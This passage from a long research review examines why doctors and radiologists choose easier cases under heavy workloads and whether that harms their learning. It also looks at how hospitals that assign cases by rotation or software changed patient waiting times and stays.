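Personal lists offer better evidence. The radiologists at the outsourcing firm had their own lists and still skipped ahead to short cases. Participants in Kagan's grocery experiment, who had no special expertise to use and no shift to hand over, also picked easier orders, although this saved them no work and earned them no money.

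Escaping work therefore can't be the only reason. Kagan's participants may have wanted to shorten the list, enjoy finishing an order, or put off the tedious ones. Some may have been applying a sensible rule. KC and colleagues note that business schools teach people to do the shortest task first to reduce average waiting time, and a worker may be more likely to think of that rule when the list is growing.

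### The smaller tasks trap

In Rusou and colleagues' apartment-price game, large tasks earned more points per look-up, but many people still chose small ones. The researchers call this the "smaller tasks trap." Participants had 15 minutes, which wasn't enough to finish all 30 tasks, and those who earned more points entered more lotteries for shopping vouchers.

The first study involved 111 psychology students. The researchers told one randomly chosen group to start with small tasks and another to start with large ones, and left a third group of 41 free to choose. After starting as instructed, the first two groups could also do whatever they liked. The average results were:

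| Group | Tasks | Look-ups | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told to start small | 8.5 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Free to choose | 5.4 | 28.9 | 11.7 |
| Told to start large | 3.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |

Students who started with large tasks earned 72 percent more points than those who started with small ones. They also completed 31 percent more look-ups in the same time, probably because students had to find each apartment's street in a printed index and a large task made more use of each search. The points therefore understated how inefficient small tasks were.

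In the free group, 22 of the 41 students began with a small task, about what chance would produce. The preference was clearer in the second study, where 89 of 136 students at another college, or 65 percent, began with a small task. Small tasks made up 84 percent of the tasks those 89 students did, and the students earned an average of 7.7 points, compared with 11.3 for those who began with a large task. That comparison is weaker than the one in the first study, because slower students may have preferred small tasks.

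Rusou and colleagues argue that students who began with small tasks weren't just warming up, since they mostly kept doing small tasks. But the students told to start with large tasks also stuck with them, which complicates the idea that small tasks are a trap. These students averaged 3.9 points per task, so nearly all of their tasks must have been large. If small tasks had a strong pull, more of these students would have switched to them once they were free to. Many people may just continue with whatever they did first.

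### Less effort or more items finished

The small tasks took less time and less work, so the game can't show which of these appealed to people. The session lasted 15 minutes whichever tasks they chose. A small task was less demanding only for someone who compared it with the next large task and ignored the rest of the session.

Students who described themselves as more analytical did somewhat fewer small tasks (a correlation of −0.24). Rusou and colleagues suggest that people who rate themselves as less analytical may dislike mental effort more, or may count finished tasks because that is easier than comparing one point for three look-ups with four points for nine.

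Other experiments separate the desire to avoid effort from the desire to finish. Kool and colleagues' participants chose less demanding work even when they expected a longer session, so they can't have been trying to save time. Rusou's team also cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which participants gave up rewards to avoid a high-effort task.

Amar and colleagues found that people with several debts tended to pay off the small ones first, regardless of interest rates, even when this left them owing more overall. They seem to have wanted to close accounts, which putting $100 toward a large debt may not do. Effort is a poor explanation, because putting $100 toward a large debt takes no more effort than putting it toward a small one.

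*The Completion over Progression Effect*, a conference poster (Guo, 2024), also reports two studies in which people preferred completing a task to making progress on one. The effect was greater in people with a stronger urge to finish what they start. However, progress can also make hard work more attractive, an idea Devine and Otto explored in two experiments on when people choose effort. If they are right, a radiologist might mind reading a long CT less when she can see how far through it she is.

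### Giving up on a hard item

People may also turn to other work only after a hard item has frustrated them. In *When opportunities backfire*, Gneezy, Nelidov and colleagues (2023) gave participants 25 minutes to find ten differences between two pictures. Participants who finished earned €3, plus one cent for every second left.

In one group, 49 people each had a single hard pair of pictures. Another 49 each had two hard pairs, could switch between them freely, and needed to finish only one. They were less likely than the first group to finish and earned 35 percent less on average, though they could have done as well by ignoring the second pair.

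The researchers then gave 60 people one hard pair and one easier pair, without saying which was which. The easier pair was worth 38 percent more in expected earnings. Even so, participants did worse than they would have if each had been given just one of the two pairs at random.

Gneezy and colleagues found that time spent looking over the options at the start explained little of the loss, and they saw no sign that people with two options tried less hard. They think people switched when progress was slow. This seems plausible, since the first few differences in a new pair are probably easier to find than the last two in an old one.

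The experiment suggests that just having other work available can make people worse at sticking with something hard. A radiologist who opens a difficult CT, sees no obvious answer and goes back to the list would be doing much the same thing. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer easy items, because participants didn't know which pair was easier and had to finish only one. When the researchers surveyed managers, many didn't expect extra options to hurt, and some would have paid to provide them.

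### The last hours of a shift

A doctor near the end of a shift has an obvious reason to avoid a long case. Chan studied this in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (2018). The figures below come from Chan's 2015 working paper, which covers 23,990 shifts at one academic emergency department.

The doctors were on salary, with a 10 percent bonus that depended partly on RVUs per hour. They had to finish treating nearly every patient they accepted, and commonly stayed two or three hours past the end of a shift without extra pay. They accepted up to two or three patients an hour early in a shift, but almost none in the last two or three hours.

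Patients whom doctors accepted in the last hour of a shift had stays about 45 percent shorter than those accepted at least seven hours before the end. To test whether doctors were choosing easy patients, Chan predicted each patient's length of stay from what doctors could see before accepting them, such as age, urgency and main complaint. The predicted stay was only 5.4 percent shorter in the last hour. Adding information that doctors usually learn later, such as diagnoses, revealed essentially no further selection.

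Doctors at this hospital were therefore mostly taking fewer patients and spending less time on each, rather than picking easier ones. The slight move toward healthier patients may not have been the doctors' choice, because it was somewhat stronger in shifts with no overlapping colleague, when the triage nurse assigned patients.

This is hard to reconcile with the larger changes that Chang and Obermeyer found late in a shift, unless those changes came partly from busy shifts having easier patients. Chan avoided that problem by measuring the time left until the end of the shift, so 5.4 percent is probably the better guide to end-of-shift selection. It may not apply everywhere, because Chan describes strong norms at this hospital against picking among patients, though colleagues tolerated doctors who took fewer patients late in a shift.

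Because shifts lasted from seven to twelve hours, Chan could also separate fatigue from wanting to go home. A doctor eight hours into a shift might have one hour left or four. The hours already worked explained only a small part of the shorter stays, so the approaching end of the shift mattered more.

Chan found that refusing patients late in a shift was close to the best policy available. Doctors ordered more tests for patients they accepted in the last hour and were 5.7 percentage points more likely to admit them to the hospital, compared with an average admission rate of 27 percent. They seem to have used tests and admissions to save time. In Chan's simulations, giving doctors enough late patients to keep them an hour longer added $5,500 in hospital spending per shift.

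Doctors also considered their own time. Within an hour of their normal finishing time, they were willing to spend about $990 of the hospital's money to save an hour of their own, compared with a market wage of $120 an hour. The extra tests and admissions didn't occur in shifts where a colleague had arrived at least four hours before the end, which gave the doctor time to wind down.

Chan found that doctors prolonged patients' stays when they expected more work to arrive, which he calls "foot-dragging." Picking easy items is therefore only one way to limit one's workload. A worker who can't choose the next case may still be able to finish the current one slowly.

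### An experiment on choosing under load

KC and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to learn why people choose easier work under load. According to the 2017 working paper, 232 people took part for $20 each. They all spent three minutes typing out a page of text from a sideways image. About half also had to listen to a song and count how often five words came up.

Participants rated their sense of progress and how good they felt about finishing the typing. They then chose between two versions of a word puzzle, one described as difficult and the other as easy, although everyone got the same puzzle. In the high-load group, 14.4 percent (16 of 111) chose the difficult version, compared with 38.8 percent (47 of 121) in the low-load group.

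Pay can't explain the difference, since both versions paid the same. But people chose after the extra load had ended, whereas an emergency physician with eight patients still has to care for all eight while choosing a ninth. The experiment therefore tests how people choose after a taxing task more than whether they choose easy items to get relief from a long list.

The working paper attributes the result to the pleasure of completing tasks. The researchers expected busy participants to feel they had accomplished more and to choose easy work to keep that feeling going. But people in the high-load group felt less good about finishing and reported less progress. Across all participants, those who felt better about the first task were more likely to choose the difficult puzzle.

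That looks more like discouragement than enjoyment of finishing things. People who have just struggled with one task may not want to risk struggling with another. They may also hope that finishing something easy will cheer them up, in which case the pleasure of finishing would still play a part. But participants rated how they felt about the previous task, not how they expected to feel after the next one. The ratings also explained little of the estimated effect of load, which fell only from 1.33 to 1.16 after adjusting for them.

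The explanation changed before publication. In the abstract of the 2020 version, KC and colleagues attribute the laboratory result to fatigue and the sense of progress people get from completing tasks. In the working paper, they had tested progress as an explanation and found no support for it. Fatigue fits the 2017 design better than pleasure does.

In the working paper's two pilot studies, some participants were told to imagine being very busy. In the first study, 13 of 25 of them chose the easiest task, compared with 6 of 25 who were not told this. In the second, 35 of 43 did, compared with 27 of 45. These results are weak evidence because people told to imagine being busy may simply do what they think a busy person would do.

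### Who handled the data

A more serious problem is that most of the experiment's authors can't check it. Francesca Gino ran the data collection and analysis for the laboratory study, according to Staats's statement on the co-authors' website, Many Co-Authors. Her three co-authors all say there that they never had the raw data. When asked whether they had the data needed to reproduce the published results, two were not sure and one said no.

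Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation had found her research on lying and cheating relied on falsified data. Gino denies the allegations and sued the university in 2023. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but didn't decide whether she had committed misconduct.

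Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on her breach-of-contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The court had not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim and its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence were still pending.

The paper on task selection appeared in *Management Science* and isn't one of the four papers at issue. Those date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, and the 2020 paper appeared in a psychology journal. As of June 2026, the *Management Science* page for the task selection paper showed no retraction or expression of concern. Nothing here shows that the experiment's data are false, but the experiment deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

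### The case without that experiment

The claim that people choose easier work under load is only slightly weaker without the experiment. The hospital records, which Gino didn't handle, support it. So does Kagan's experiment, in which participants picked easy items more often just after a new order arrived.

Without the experiment, the reasons for the habit are less certain. The idea that doctors take easy patients because finishing feels good then rests on studies of students and people in debt, which make the motive plausible, but none of them involved doctors choosing patients.

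Some evidence from hospitals supports fatigue as an explanation. In *Decision Fatigue in Physicians*, Ye, Yi and Zhong studied 240,000 emergency department visits and found that doctors with more patients ordered less and admitted fewer people. Taking a break lessened these effects. The study is about treatment decisions rather than which patients doctors pick, but it suggests a test. If fatigue drives easy picks, doctors should make fewer of them just after a break, even if their patient load hasn't changed.

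Fear of blame is the hardest motive to assess, because none of these studies isolates it. Residents were slow to claim patients with ambiguous complaints, and they might have been afraid of being blamed for a mistake. But those patients also tend to need more tests and more thought, so residents might have been just as slow if they only wanted to avoid the extra work.

Quick but uncertain cases, such as normal chest X-rays, would help to show whether reviewers are avoiding effort or blame. A radiologist avoiding effort would take the X-ray first, while one avoiding blame might prefer a long scan with an obvious diagnosis. If she is avoiding blame, her preference for the long scan should weaken when a second radiologist also signs the report.

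## Whether avoiding hard cases makes people worse at their work

Kouchaki, one of KC's co-authors, told Fast Company that avoiding hard tasks indefinitely "cuts off opportunities to learn and improve one's skills." On this view, a radiologist who always leaves the abdominal CTs to her colleagues will slowly become a worse radiologist. The argument has three premises:

1. Hard cases teach people more than easy ones do.
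2. People who prefer easy cases end up seeing fewer hard ones.
3. The missing practice makes them slower or less accurate later.

KC and colleagues argue that much of what people learn from repeating a task is its intricacies, and that someone who sticks to easy work may never encounter these. They also acknowledge that always taking the harder task may be a mistake.

### What residents learn from complex patients

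The best evidence that hard cases teach more comes from emergency medicine residents at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Task Allocation and Training in Nonprofit Emergency Departments* (Chu, 2024) analyzed two years of records from the hospital's four-year program. Chu predicted whether each patient would need a hospital bed, using what staff knew when the patient arrived. She labeled patients who probably would need one "complex" and the rest "simple".

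Over four years of training, the time that residents' complex patients spent in the department fell by 9.4 percent, while the time for simple patients didn't change.

This shows where residents improved, but not which patients they learned from. They may have learned about complex patients by treating simple ones, which Chu assumes they can't do, and from lectures and supervisors.

Residents may also learn from simple patients. They went from seeing about three patients per eight-hour shift to almost eight, mainly by handling more simple patients at once. They also began ordering the first test or treatment sooner for both simple and complex patients. Treating more patients at once may hide some of this progress, because a resident who works faster can still leave each patient waiting as long as before.

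Chu also compared the length of complex patients' stays with how many complex patients the resident had already treated. When residents had treated 10 percent more of these patients, stays were about 0.4 percent shorter. But the estimate covers only 1,202 patients, and residents differed in experience mostly because some were further along in the program. Extra months of any kind of training might have helped as much.

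Residents got faster, but their decisions about whom to send home showed no sign of getting better. Patients were about as likely to return within 14 days whether their resident was new or experienced. But supervising physicians also examine these patients and may catch a new resident's mistakes.

### Who misses out on hard cases

Taking easy cases first deprives people of practice only if someone else does the hard ones, as can happen in a shared pool. The radiologists at the outsourcing firm had personal lists, so reordering changed when they got their practice but not how much they got.

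The study McCoin describes found that residents who choose their own patients get uneven practice, but it didn't examine how they performed after training.

At UCSF, supervisors guide residents' choice of patients, and avoiding hard cases doesn't seem to have been a problem. Among patients treated either by emergency residents or by senior physicians working alone, residents treated 77 percent of the complex ones and 58 percent of the simple ones.

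First-year residents were 15 percent less likely to get a complex patient when the waiting room was fairly full than when it was fairly empty. They missed some hard cases at busy times even with supervisors involved. Chu takes this as a sign that the hospital teaches less when slow treatment would keep more people waiting.

### Doctors who lean toward easy patients

The claim that picking easy cases does long-run harm rests mainly on a comparison between doctors in the 2017 working paper. KC and colleagues estimated how much each additional patient in a doctor's care changed that doctor's chance of picking an easy patient next. They then split the doctors at the median of this estimate.

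The half of doctors more inclined to pick easy patients when workload was high took 5.6 percent longer per patient, after adjustment for patients' characteristics, the time of the visit and how busy the department was. The average patient was in a doctor's care for 3.2 hours, so the difference is about 11 minutes. With fewer adjustments, the difference ranged from about 3 to 10 percent. These doctors also earned 0.291 fewer relative value units (RVUs) per patient, compared with an overall average of 5.15.

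KC and colleagues ranked the doctors by how much they favored easy cases and measured their speed over the same two years, so the comparison can't show whether doctors who favored easy cases more became slower, improved less, or were slower all along.

Being slow could also lead doctors to prefer easy cases. A slow doctor who already has eight patients has more reason to choose an easy patient next than a fast doctor who will soon discharge three of hers.

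The adjustment for difficulty may be incomplete, because it divides patients into only two levels of severity. This especially affects the RVU result, since RVUs depend on the patient's main diagnosis. If doctors more inclined to avoid hard cases also took the simpler cases among patients classed as hard, they would earn fewer RVUs per patient however skilled they were. Taking simpler cases should have made them look faster, so it doesn't explain why their patients stayed longer. But the longer stays may have had other causes, such as existing illnesses that the adjustment missed.

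The ranking is also an odd measure of avoidance, because a doctor who took easy patients all day, busy or not, would fall in the less inclined half. If each doctor's estimate is added to the common one, as is usual, caseload barely affected the choices of the middle-ranked doctor.

The difference between the halves could be due to chance. KC and colleagues don't say how many doctors they compared, which matters more than the number of visits. They seem to have calculated their margin of error as if all 93,675 visits were independent. The standard error for the difference between easy and hard patients is 0.007 in this analysis, but 0.056 in another that used the same number of visits. The two models differ in other ways, but if the margin of error on the 5.6 percent is too small by a similar factor, the result would not be statistically significant.

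Even if the difference is real, lost practice probably explains little of it. Without the adjustment for easy patients, the RVU gap was about twice as large, at 0.54 to 0.64. An easy patient brought in about 3 fewer RVUs than a hard one, so the doctors more inclined to pick easy patients must have had roughly 8 to 11 percentage points more of them. Hard patients would still have made up about 77 percent of these doctors' patients, compared with 87 percent for the other half.

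At the learning rate Chu estimated, that much less practice would make a doctor about half a percent slower, or a tenth of the reported difference. This calculation is rough because senior doctors may learn at a different rate from residents and the two studies define hard patients differently.

The published version drops "Long-Term" from its title. In it, KC and colleagues report a link between easier tasks and slower learning, which is closer to a test of the argument. But doctors may have little room to get faster at treating a sprained wrist, so their times could improve less on easy patients even if treating those patients didn't affect their skill with hard ones.

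### Radiologists' past choices and present speed

Ibanez and colleagues tested whether reading cases out of order affected a radiologist's later speed. They calculated the share of her earlier cases that she had read out of order, first using all of them and then only those from previous shifts. They report that this share didn't affect her current speed. The radiologists were still getting faster, as their reading times fell by nearly 5 percent with each unit of experience, which is probably a year.

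The result may be less conclusive than it looks. The estimated effects and their standard errors all round to zero at four decimal places, which is surprisingly precise for a share, given that a similar share in the next analysis has a standard error of 0.0145. If the variable was instead a running count of deviations, an effect that rounds to zero for each deviation could still add up over many of them. For example, an increase of 0.004 percent per deviation would come to about 4 percent after a thousand deviations.

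The brief slowdown after a radiologist read the shortest case on the list may have come from a break in concentration. It probably didn't come from lost skill, because that wouldn't return within a few cases. The share of shortest cases a radiologist had read so far in her shift had no significant effect on her speed.

These results are some evidence that reordering does no lasting harm to speed. They are little evidence for or against the learning argument, because these radiologists still had to read their hard cases and so should lose no skill even if the argument is right.

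### Repetition, variety and difficulty

Researchers have also studied whether people learn more by repeating one task or by doing several. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* (KC and Staats, 2012) examines more than 6,500 procedures by 71 heart surgeons in the ten years after a bypass operation performed on a beating heart was introduced. Because the operation was new, the records include nearly all of each surgeon's experience with it.

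Experience with the new operation improved surgeons' performance at it more than experience with related heart operations did. Bypass operations differ in the number and type of blood vessels involved. Doing a wider range of them had opposite effects on performance depending on whether the variety was in the new operation or the related ones. Neither effect was linear, so more variety didn't consistently help or hurt.

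*A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) examines specialization and variety in the work of people who maintain software. The research goes back to Narayanan's 2007 dissertation, *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects*, which used data from an offshore services firm in India. The three authors favor a mix of specialized and varied work, as the 2009 paper's title suggests.

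Varied cases aren't necessarily hard, though. A radiologist can vary her work by reading easy X-rays of wrists, chests and knees. The surgeons' results are more useful for suggesting that people mostly get better at the particular thing they do. If so, a doctor who avoids hard cases should fall behind mainly on hard cases. That may not matter in a large department where specialists read all the difficult brain scans, but it matters for a resident who will soon be the only physician on a night shift.

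Missing some practice may have little visible effect. American emergency medicine residencies last three or four years. *Four- and three-year emergency medicine residency graduates perform similarly* compared new graduates of both kinds with experienced doctors whom a national group had recently hired. The three-year and four-year graduates performed similarly in their first year of practice. The two kinds of program may attract different people, which could hide a benefit of the extra year.

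Chu's results also suggest the benefit would be small. Each doubling of time in the program shortened complex patients' stays by about 3 percent, so going from three years to four would shorten them by about 1.4 percent.

Small losses can still add up over a career. Chu simulated a hospital that trained its residents less in order to shorten current patients' stays by 2 percent. Graduates took 307 minutes per complex patient under current training. With less training, they took almost 17 minutes longer and treated 520 fewer complex patients in 30 years. Chu assumed that doctors learn nothing after residency, so the simulation probably overstates the loss.

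### An experiment that would settle it

KC and colleagues call their long-run measure "somewhat coarse" and suggest a longer field experiment. To test the learning argument, researchers would have to assign cases instead of recording which ones people choose.

Radiology would suit such an experiment well, because researchers can give everyone the same old scans with known diagnoses. They could test trainees on a set of these scans and then randomly assign them to three groups for six months. One group would read the usual mix of cases, another more hard cases, and the third more easy ones. The groups should spend equal time reading rather than read equal numbers of scans, because hard scans take longer.

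Everyone would then read the same new set of easy and hard scans, and the researchers would compare accuracy and speed. If trainees learn more overall from hard cases, those who had more of them should do better on the whole set. If practice helps only with the kind of case practiced, they should do better on the hard scans and worse on the easy ones. A second test, six months after everyone had returned to the usual mix of cases, would show whether any loss lasted.

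Small differences would be easier to detect if everyone read the same scans, because differences between patients couldn't distort the comparison. At Chu's learning rate, halving a resident's practice with complex patients would lengthen those patients' stays by only about 3 percent. Stays vary so much that an experiment in which doctors treated their usual patients would need about 2,500 complex patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. It would need more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar stays.

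The researchers could also let one group choose from a shared pool, to measure how much choice changes which cases people see. They would have to keep the assigned mixes within the range trainees already get, since it would be wrong to withhold hard cases from people who will soon have to handle them alone.

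## What happened when the choice was removed or narrowed

Several hospitals have stopped letting doctors choose their next case, and most reported shorter waits or stays afterward. All of them compared the periods before and after the change rather than running a randomized trial, and staffing, crowding or the pandemic usually changed in between. One hospital made the opposite change, letting emergency physicians divide patients among themselves, and its patients also left sooner.

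### Assigning scans to radiologists

Neuroradiologists at Texas Children's Hospital complained that some colleagues read less than their share and that others preferred quick scans. In December 2020, the department began using software to assign non-urgent MRIs and CTs to individual radiologists during weekday working hours. Urgent scans stayed in a shared pool.

*Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists' Workloads More Equitable* (McKee, 2021) reports that the hospital compared turnaround times in the first three months of 2020 with those in the same months of 2021. The average for urgent scans fell from 83 minutes to 59, even though radiologists could still choose these scans. The average for non-urgent scans rose from 142 minutes to 144. Because non-urgent scans outnumbered urgent ones by more than four to one, the average across all scans fell by only about 2 minutes.

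Assignment mainly changed who did the work. The standard deviation of radiologists' hourly RVUs fell by 26 percent, as the four least productive radiologists did more and the four most productive did less. Since RVUs don't account for a scan's difficulty, this doesn't show whether radiologists shared the hard scans more evenly. The comparison also covers a short time, and the pandemic reached Texas during the first period.

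Radiologists read 91 percent of the scans the software gave them, and colleagues read the rest. Sher, who presented the results, advises hospitals not to make radiologists read scans they aren't comfortable with. That exception is sensible, but a radiologist could also use it to avoid tedious scans.

Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York used to pick CTs from a few large lists. New software then assigned the scans, starting with patients who had the soonest appointments and then going from oldest to newest. *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions* (Law, Terzic and colleagues, 2024) compared the year before the pandemic with a year starting in July 2020, a total of 232,022 CTs.

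The average turnaround fell from 337 minutes to 251 for patients with an appointment the same day, and from 914 to 474 for other patients. Urgent requests for a report fell from about 25 a day to 10. The paper reports that these requests made up 10.6 percent of CTs before the change, but its counts of 6,345 requests and 113,676 scans give 5.6 percent. The share after the change was 2.3 percent.

The hospital also began emailing radiologists about upcoming appointments. It had 8 percent more radiologists on duty, and although the paper reports a 9 percent rise in scans, the counts show a rise of only 4 percent, so each radiologist probably had slightly less to read.

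Waiting times at one of the hospital's surgical clinics suggest that other things changed too. The median wait to see the surgeon fell from 33 minutes to 21 for patients who had a CT that day, but it also fell from 27 to 18 for similar patients who didn't, which faster CT reports can't explain.

The software removed the radiologists' choice and also used appointment information that wasn't in the old lists. A hospital can improve the order of a list without removing the choice. Law and colleagues cite a system by Halsted and Froehle that ranked scans by medical urgency, the patient's psychological state and waiting time, but let radiologists pick freely. Turnaround times didn't change, even though the number of scans had grown.

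### Rotation in an emergency department

The emergency department at Mayo Clinic Arizona used to put all its charts in one rack, in the order the charge nurse thought best, and doctors picked the ones they wanted. In June 2012, a computer began assigning each patient to a doctor one minute after registration. Each doctor got three patients at the start of a shift, and after that new patients went to each doctor in turn, regardless of how sick the patients were or how many a doctor already had. The computer stopped assigning patients to a doctor 90 minutes before the end of the shift, or after 16 patients.

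Traub and colleagues compared the last year of free choice with the first year of rotation, about 24,000 visits each. The main results, before any adjustment, were:

| Measure | Free choice | Rotation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median stay | 232 minutes | 207 minutes |
| Median time until a doctor claimed the patient | 39 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Patients who left before seeing a doctor | 0.73% | 0.36% |
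| Complaints per 1,000 visits | 9.0 | 5.4 |

The hospital's average occupancy also fell, from 91 percent to 83 percent, and the department had to hold admitted patients for lack of a bed on 6 days, down from 31. Doctors had slightly fewer patients per hour. After adjustment for these and other differences, stays were 8 percent shorter under rotation.

The improvement lasted through the first four years of rotation. In *The durability of operational improvements with rotational patient assignment*, Traub, Saghafian and colleagues (2018) estimated that rotation saved 20, 13, 10 and 17 minutes per patient in successive years, after adjusting for occupancy and held patients. Annual visits grew by a quarter over those years.

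It is less clear that rotation worked by stopping doctors from picking easy patients, because the researchers didn't measure whether doctors had been doing so. If doctors had been, rotation should have helped the sicker patients most. But in the adjusted results, stays were 11 percent shorter for patients who went home, with no clear change for those admitted to the hospital. Traub and colleagues think the main benefit was that every patient had a doctor immediately. Under the old system, nurses were often unsure who was responsible for a patient no doctor had picked up.

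Some people at the hospital called the new system "mercilessly fair." Doctors could still trade patients if they thought it would be safer, though they rarely did. Trading is harder to abuse than skipping, since a colleague has to agree to take the patient.

In early 2026, the same department let one doctor leave the rotation on five Mondays to treat patients with minor problems in a separate area with chairs. That doctor could choose additional patients. *Dedicated Vertical Physician Pilot in a Rotational Patient Assignment Emergency Department* (Hodgson, Monas and colleagues, 2026) compared these days with three earlier Mondays.

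The doctor in the separate area saw a median of 17 patients, compared with 14 for the same shift under ordinary rotation. But stays across the department hardly changed, and the doctor may have had easier cases, since only 4 percent of the patients in the chairs later needed a bed, compared with 22 percent before. Of the 29 other doctors who answered a survey, 9 found their workload manageable, compared with 15 of 18 on ordinary days, and only 1 wanted to continue. The pilot was too small to show much about speed, but it is useful evidence of how colleagues felt when one doctor got the easy cases.

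### A separate queue for each doctor

A nurse in the emergency department at Kaiser Permanente's South Sacramento hospital already assigned patients to doctors in rotation, partly to stop doctors from selecting easier ones. In August 2008, the nurse began assigning patients at triage instead of when they reached a bed, which gave each doctor a separate queue in the waiting room.

The department's area for minor cases kept the old system, so Song and colleagues could compare how stays changed in the two areas. Across 231,081 visits, the new system was associated with stays in the main area that were 10 percent shorter, a reduction of about 32 minutes for a typical patient of medium severity. They found no sign that doctors were ordering fewer X-rays or admitting more patients to save time.

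This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it removes the effect of anything that lengthened or shortened stays by the same percentage in both areas. But the areas treated very different patients, with average stays of 248 and 96 minutes. Doctors in the main area also got their own beds and nurses along with their own queues, so the study can't isolate the effect of the queues.

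Standard queueing theory predicts that separate queues will be slower than a shared one, because one doctor may be idle while another doctor's patients wait. That kind of waiting did happen in Sacramento, where a doctor recalled patients sitting in the waiting room while a bed was open. Any gain from separate queues must have been large enough to outweigh that loss.

Song and colleagues attribute the gain to less social loafing near the end of a shift. Doctors' discharge rates rose more in the two hours before new assignments stopped than in the two hours after. The difference was 0.05 patients per hour, or about one patient every ten shifts, so it probably explains little of the gain. Doctors may also have moved patients through their own beds more efficiently.

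### Letting doctors divide the patients

Chan's *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (2016) studied an emergency department that gave doctors more choice. The details below come from the 2014 working version, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, which covers 380,699 visits over six years.

The department had two treatment areas, each usually staffed by two doctors. In the first area, a triage nurse sent patients in and the two doctors decided who would take each one. In the second, each doctor had assigned beds, so the nurse chose the doctor by choosing the bed. In March 2010, the doctors in the second area began sharing the beds and dividing the patients themselves. Most of the doctors worked in both areas, and nothing else changed at the same time.

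After the switch, stays in the second area fell by 11 to 15 percent, or 20 to 25 minutes per patient, relative to stays in the first area. Stanford University's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* gives the same percentages for the published study. Chan found no significant change in deaths, hospital admissions, return visits or costs, although the estimate for deaths was too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

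The department later repeated the experiment by accident when it gave the nurse control of assignment in both areas in May 2011. It found that this made the department much less efficient and reversed the decision in January 2012.

Chan attributes the difference to foot-dragging by doctors who want to avoid new patients. A nurse in another room can see how many patients a doctor has but not how much work those patients still need. If she sends new patients to whichever doctor has fewer, a doctor who has finished with a patient can look busy by delaying the discharge.

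In Chan's model, a doctor with little work left delays a discharge by:

Delay = K(π − ½) / 2Δ

K is how much the doctor dislikes taking another patient. Δ is the length of time within which the next patient will arrive. If two doctors have different numbers of patients, π is the chance that the nurse gives the next patient to the doctor with fewer. When patients arrive twice as fast, Δ halves and the delay doubles. When π is ½, the nurse ignores the doctors' caseloads, so stalling gains nothing and the delay is zero.

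But ignoring caseloads sends new patients to overworked doctors as often as to idle ones. In the model, the nurse does best by partly ignoring caseloads. Two doctors in the same room can do better than the nurse, because each can often see whether the other is really busy.

Chan tested this explanation by looking at how doctors responded to patients who had arrived at the hospital but didn't yet have a treatment area. When nurses assigned patients, each additional arrival per hour lengthened the stays of patients already in treatment by 0.6 percent, but additional arrivals had no effect when doctors divided the patients themselves. This difference was large enough to account for the whole advantage of letting doctors decide.

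Doctors also stalled much more when no colleague was there to see it. Under nurse assignment, new arrivals increased stalling about five times as much for a doctor alone in the treatment area as for one with a colleague there. A doctor alone in the entire department didn't stall, since nobody else could take the next patient.

Chan's result seems to conflict with the results from Arizona and Sacramento, but the hospitals were comparing different things. What matters most may be whether a doctor can avoid the next patient by keeping the current one:

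| How patients got a doctor | Could a doctor avoid new patients by working slowly? |
|---|---|
| Nurse assignment in Chan's study | Yes, if the nurse favored doctors with fewer patients |
| Two doctors dividing patients in Chan's study | Less easily, because the other doctor could see |
| Free choice in Arizona | Yes, by leaving charts in the rack |
| Rotation on arrival in Arizona | No, except by reaching the end of the shift |
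| Rotation on reaching a bed in Sacramento | Partly, because occupied beds kept patients in the waiting room |
| Rotation at triage in Sacramento | No, because waiting patients already had a doctor |

According to this explanation, rotation at arrival and a well-informed colleague solve the same problem. Citing Chan's work, Traub and colleagues suggest that free choice may be better than assignment by nurses but still not be the best system. None of these hospitals compared rotation with having two doctors divide patients between themselves, so it isn't clear which is faster.

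### When colleagues can restrain picking

Chan's study is good evidence that colleagues can discourage stalling, but it didn't measure whether doctors picked easier patients. The doctors also had far less choice than a radiologist with a hundred scans on her screen. The nurse still decided which patients went to each treatment area and when, so the two doctors mostly had to settle who would take the next patient.

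Suppose two doctors share a room, and two patients are waiting, one with an ankle injury and one with unexplained abdominal pain. If one doctor takes the ankle injury, the other knows who left her the harder patient and may do the same next time, which should discourage picking easy cases. On a platform with over a hundred radiologists working from home, a skipped scan goes to someone the radiologist may never meet, who may not know that anyone skipped it.

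Even colleagues who can see the list may not be able to prove that someone is avoiding a case, because that person might really be busy. Bergey, the radiology executive, described "passive" cherry-picking to Health Imaging, in which radiologists slow down or look busy until someone else takes an unwanted scan at the top of the list. Once it is gone, different radiologists quickly take the next five, a pattern everyone can see.

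For peer observation to work, colleagues also have to care about each other. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese (2026) studied permanent and contracted doctors in a public hospital's emergency department. Permanent doctors worked more unpaid overtime to discharge patients promptly, but only when this helped other permanent staff. Peer observation may therefore restrain contractors who share a pool of cases less than it restrained the doctors in Chan's department.

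Being watched can have bad effects too. Silver (2020), in *Haste or Waste?*, found that colleagues who induce an emergency physician to work faster also lead her to order fewer tests, and that some patients die as a result. Speed is easier to see than good judgment, and if colleagues mainly notice how many patients someone finishes, their attention could even encourage picking easy ones.

### Rules that leave some choice

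Lagzi and colleagues propose hiding some scans from radiologists instead of assigning them cases. Quiroga told West Virginia University that a platform could temporarily hide well-paid routine scans that are far from their deadlines when expedited scans are about to miss theirs. For example, if a routine scan is due in eight hours and an expedited one in 20 minutes, radiologists would see only the expedited one. Quiroga says radiologists wouldn't notice and the change would cost almost nothing.

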